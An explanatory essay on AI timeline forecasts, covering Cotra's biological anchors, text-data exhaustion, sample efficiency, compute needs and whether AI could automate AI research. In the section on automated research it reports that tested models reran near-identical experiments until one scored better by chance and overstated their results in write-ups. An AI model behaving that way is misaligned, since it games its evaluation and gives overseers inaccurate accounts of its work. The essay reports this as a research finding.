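In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the estimate on several "biological anchors". The simplest, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training takes as many operations as a brain performs while a person grows up:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

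The lifetime anchor is the brain's computation per second multiplied by the number of seconds it runs, so it doesn't depend on the amount of sensory data. A blind person's brain is about as large as anyone else's and runs for as many seconds, so the cases of sensory deprivation do not change the anchor.

Human data matters more in the anchors that Cotra preferred. The research group Epoch AI explained in 2022 that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and gave 65% to three anchors that combine a brain-sized network with the data needs of known algorithms. The lowest of the three centres on 10^32 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times the brain's rate, so 10^32 FLOP is enough for 10^16 seconds, or ten million human lifetimes. Nearly all of the gap between this figure and the 10^24 operations a brain performs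 in one lifetime comes from the assumption that machines learn much less from each second than people do.

Cotra had several reasons for distrusting the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes of text, by Cotra's count, and still couldn't do most jobs that involve language. Babies may also be born with priors that a machine would have to learn. And 10^24 FLOP was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which cost about $1 million. If so little compute were enough, some company would probably have succeeded already. Cotra raised the estimate about a thousandfold to allow for less efficient algorithms, then largely ruled out amounts of compute that companies could easily have tried, which left a median of about 10^28 FLOP.

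Developers have since used well over 10^24 FLOP to train models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 20 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Either current algorithms get less out of each operation than the brain does, or the brain performs more than 10^15 useful operations per second.

Cotra's median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the later revisions. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030.

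The early forecasts were wrong mainly about algorithms. They assumed that better algorithms would make each operation about 30% more useful every year, but the measured improvement was threefold a year. With spending and hardware included, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Over five years, that is 140,000-fold growth instead of 600-fold.

At this pace, even large disagreements about human data move the forecast date of AGI by less than a generation. If a forecaster became convinced that AGI needs one lifetime of experience instead of ten million, and the compute required fell in proportion, the change would equal about 13 years of progress at 3.6 times a year, or about seven years at 10.7 times a year.

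### When the text runs out

Cotra treated compute as the main constraint and mostly assumed the data would be available. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated passes, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, the largest training sets would reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or somewhat earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text. Llama 4 Scout's training set of 40 trillion tokens would need to double three times to reach 300 trillion.

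Developers will probably run short of data gradually, because the best text becomes scarce first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already reduces the gains from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also argues that a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

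If intelligence needed as much sensory data as a child receives, developers would have to turn to video, and running out of text would hardly matter. The existing 300 trillion tokens of text are a million times more than a human-like learner would need, if such a learner is possible.

### Three scenarios

The table below turns these possibilities into rough amounts of compute. The first two rows use the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

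6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

This formula would give a human-like learner a tiny network, which makes no sense. The third row uses 10^14 parameters, about one per synapse.

| Scenario | Data | Training compute (FLOP) | Main bottleneck | Effect of the human cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needs a child's sensory volume | 10^14–10^15 bytes of video | 10^27–10^29 | Methods that learn well from video, and data on touch and action | Less likely |
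| Present algorithms continue | 10^13–10^14 tokens and more | 3 × 10^25–3 × 10^27 | Good text, expert examples and feedback | Almost none |
| Someone finds a human-like learner | 10^8–10^9 tokens, plus modest sensory input | 10^23–10^27 | Finding the algorithm | Somewhat more plausible |

The compute in the first row is very uncertain because it counts every two bytes of video as a token. A program that summarised each second of video in 1,000 tokens would turn a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours into 58 billion tokens, which would need only 10^21 FLOP by the same formula. LeCun's designs discard detail in this way, so someone can believe that video is essential without expecting to need a huge amount of compute. Video is also plentiful. People upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. Recordings of what someone touched, and what happened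 when they pushed it, are much harder to get.

People born blind are evidence against this scenario. By Zimmermann's figures, they receive about 30 terabytes through their other senses by age 12, less than a third of the scenario's minimum. The earlier illustration assumed a 34% chance of observing blind people's ordinary reasoning if intelligence depends on sensory volume and a 90% chance if it doesn't. With those numbers, someone who starts by giving each of the three scenarios a one-in-three probability would lower this one to 16% and raise the other two to 42% each. That shift is probably too large, because a machine without a child's inborn priors might need video that a blind child can do without.

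The human cases don't help in choosing between the second and third scenarios. Blind people don't learn by the methods that trained GPT-3, so their success is very little evidence of how far those methods can go.

The cases do answer one objection to the third scenario, that people only look data-efficient because estimates of their data leave out what they see. Keller probably learned from about 10^8 tokens of language, mostly without sight or hearing. But the "modest" sensory input may still include terabytes of touch data, and no human case is evidence that 10^8 tokens of text alone would be enough.

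The cases also can't show how hard the algorithm is to find. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think that present methods lack something fundamental. Bouchard concludes that AGI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes expects that whoever finds the missing method will need very little hardware.

### Fewer examples, more work on each

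A learner that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less compute. Blind people receive perhaps a tenth as much data as sighted people but still have full-sized brains.

People in general seem to perform a great deal of computation for each word they hear. If Cotra's figure for the brain is right, the total by age 18, counting waking hours only, is:

10^15 operations × 3.8 × 10^8 seconds ÷ 2.8 × 10^8 tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 operations per token

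A model trained with 10^26 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens would use 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per token, about 500 times less than the brain. The comparison is loose because much of the brain's work goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive.

Most known ways to learn from less data use more compute on each example. A larger network passes every token through more parameters. A system that replays old experience, or practises inside a world model, may perform thousands of imagined steps for each real one. Zitong Yang and colleagues showed the same tradeoff for text in 2025. They found pairs of related documents in a training set, trained a model to generate one document of a pair from the other, and added its output to the training data. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have produced, but finding the pairs, the extra training and generating the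 new documents all required compute.

One exception is the grid patterns that Lee and colleagues used before language training, which appeared to save both data and compute. According to the forum essay that Byrnes was answering, savings in both will probably become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

The compute needed to train a human-like learner varies widely with the number of tokens and the number of passes over them. One pass over 10^8 tokens with 10^14 parameters takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the learner instead needed 10^9 tokens and went over them 960 times, as the models in *q0* did with their text, training would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than many present models took.

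### One graphics card or a thousand

Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed will need something like "one consumer gaming GPU", even to train it from scratch. (A GPU, or graphics card, is the kind of chip that runs most AI.) A fast consumer card performs very roughly 10^14 operations per second, so it would take over 300 years to perform 10^24 operations. Byrnes can be right only if the useful part of the brain's computation is well below Cotra's estimate.

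Byrnes thinks biological parts often behave in complicated ways that do nothing useful for the system, and compares them to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe as a physical object but works in a computer as an on-off switch.

The forum essay replies that training an AGI will probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can supply. It accepts that systems with world models learn some games from very little play, but argues that a general learner also has to master language, physics, social life and tools. The finished AGI might still run on one such card, because a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it.

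Memory is also a problem for Byrnes's guess. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold 64 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has about 1,600 times as many synapses. Byrnes would presumably answer that most of what the synapses hold isn't needed either, but then his guess depends on a second large reduction.

People born without sight or hearing are little help in estimating how much compute general intelligence needs, since their brains are full-sized. The dispute over compute matters a good deal for policy because governments could monitor large data centres but could hardly keep track of every gaming computer.

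A human-like learner might also be slow to train on any hardware. Byrnes imagines ten copies of an AI that each spend an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a virtual sandcastle. If nobody can merge what the copies learned into one model, extra computers won't shorten its training, although faster ones might.

### Where recent progress has come from

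The third scenario is more likely to arrive soon if researchers are already finding algorithms that need less data. Algorithms have certainly improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's pretraining loss falling over time. This loss measures how well its models predict text before any later training, but more compute or more data would also lower it.

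Anthropic's computing figures are better evidence that algorithms matter. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, not just more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the 10^26 figure includes training after pretraining, though a commenter there thinks the largest models may have exceeded it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 100 times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime.

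These are savings in compute, and much less clearly savings in data. A new method can need fewer operations because it learns more from each example, each example takes less computation to process, or someone chose better examples. Forethought thinks that a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, and is unsure how much sample efficiency has improved.

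Patel doubts that it has improved much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy a model's data by asking it questions and training on the answers, but can't copy its training tricks this way. Patel argues that if the tricks were driving progress, rivals would take longer to catch up. This is suggestive, but staff who move between companies also take ideas with them.

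Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This gain comes from more computation per problem and needn't involve learning from fewer examples.

Many improvements help substantially only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks this will slow AI progress only slightly. But it makes a human-like algorithm harder to find on a small machine, where a good idea might look useless.

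### Whether AI could find the algorithm

AI companies hope to automate their own research and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought argues that this could work even though present models need so much data. The automated researchers would develop a more sample-efficient algorithm on digital tasks in a data centre, then use it to learn everything else. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Likewise, people use the human way of learning for string theory, although string theory played no part in its evolution.

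Once such an algorithm existed, real-world data would be fairly easy to collect. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. Forethought still expects delays, because AI systems know today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, and nobody will have written any about the methods that AI invents. Data that surpasses the best human work is also harder to make than data that copies it. But Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an explosion in AI research takes.

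The argument is weakest at its start, as Forethought partly concedes. There is plenty of data on writing code and much less on choosing a good research question, so companies may have to build training data for each part of a researcher's job.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something close to the missing skill. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

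Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training and still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. So these models had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out. This is only one task, though, and Owen and Bye say the latest models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

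AI may speed up research well before it can do all of it. AP (2026) reported that, according to the independent monitoring group METR, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR credits AI with 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts the extra computing power for experiments.

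### Whether AGI needs to learn like a person

All this may matter less if a data-hungry system can become an AGI anyway. Patel thinks such systems can at least do a great deal of office work. No one could live long enough to learn programming by reading every public program on GitHub, and even someone who did could hold only one job. A company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

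AI systems that need far more text than any person does have already solved famous open problems in mathematics. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, so a system can try many solutions, keep the correct ones and train on them. Patel describes this as using computation to make good data. This works only if the model can already find a correct answer some of the time, which is why companies still pay experts for so many examples.

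Progress is harder where answers are hard to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65% on average. That is high for work with no simple answer key, but an employer would still need someone to find and fix what the models got wrong. Robots are further behind. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

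For such reasons, Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, since even they often face problems unlike anything in the training data. According to the forum essay, however, models could stay 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate work quickly. People would keep an advantage only where collecting the data and training and running a model cost more than their wages, and where the work changes too fast for retraining to keep up. One of the essay's readers thinks much larger versions of present models will probably be AGI, but a "hobbled" kind that is slow to learn deep skills.

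In 2020, Cotra took the stricter view that a single model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy. The model might not need to be trained on those skills to learn them. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 got much better at a board game by playing it ten times, which no earlier model had managed, and that they improved almost as much as people do. This weakens Patel's claim that a model needs vast amounts of data to learn each new skill, though a board game gives clearer feedback than most jobs.

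If models can learn quickly once they have read trillions of words, AGI may not need a child's sample efficiency from the start. A shortage of data would then matter most for skills that people rarely write down and computers can't easily check, including many manual skills. Blind and deafblind people provide little evidence that models could learn manual skills from scarce data, because they have had touch and movement all their lives.
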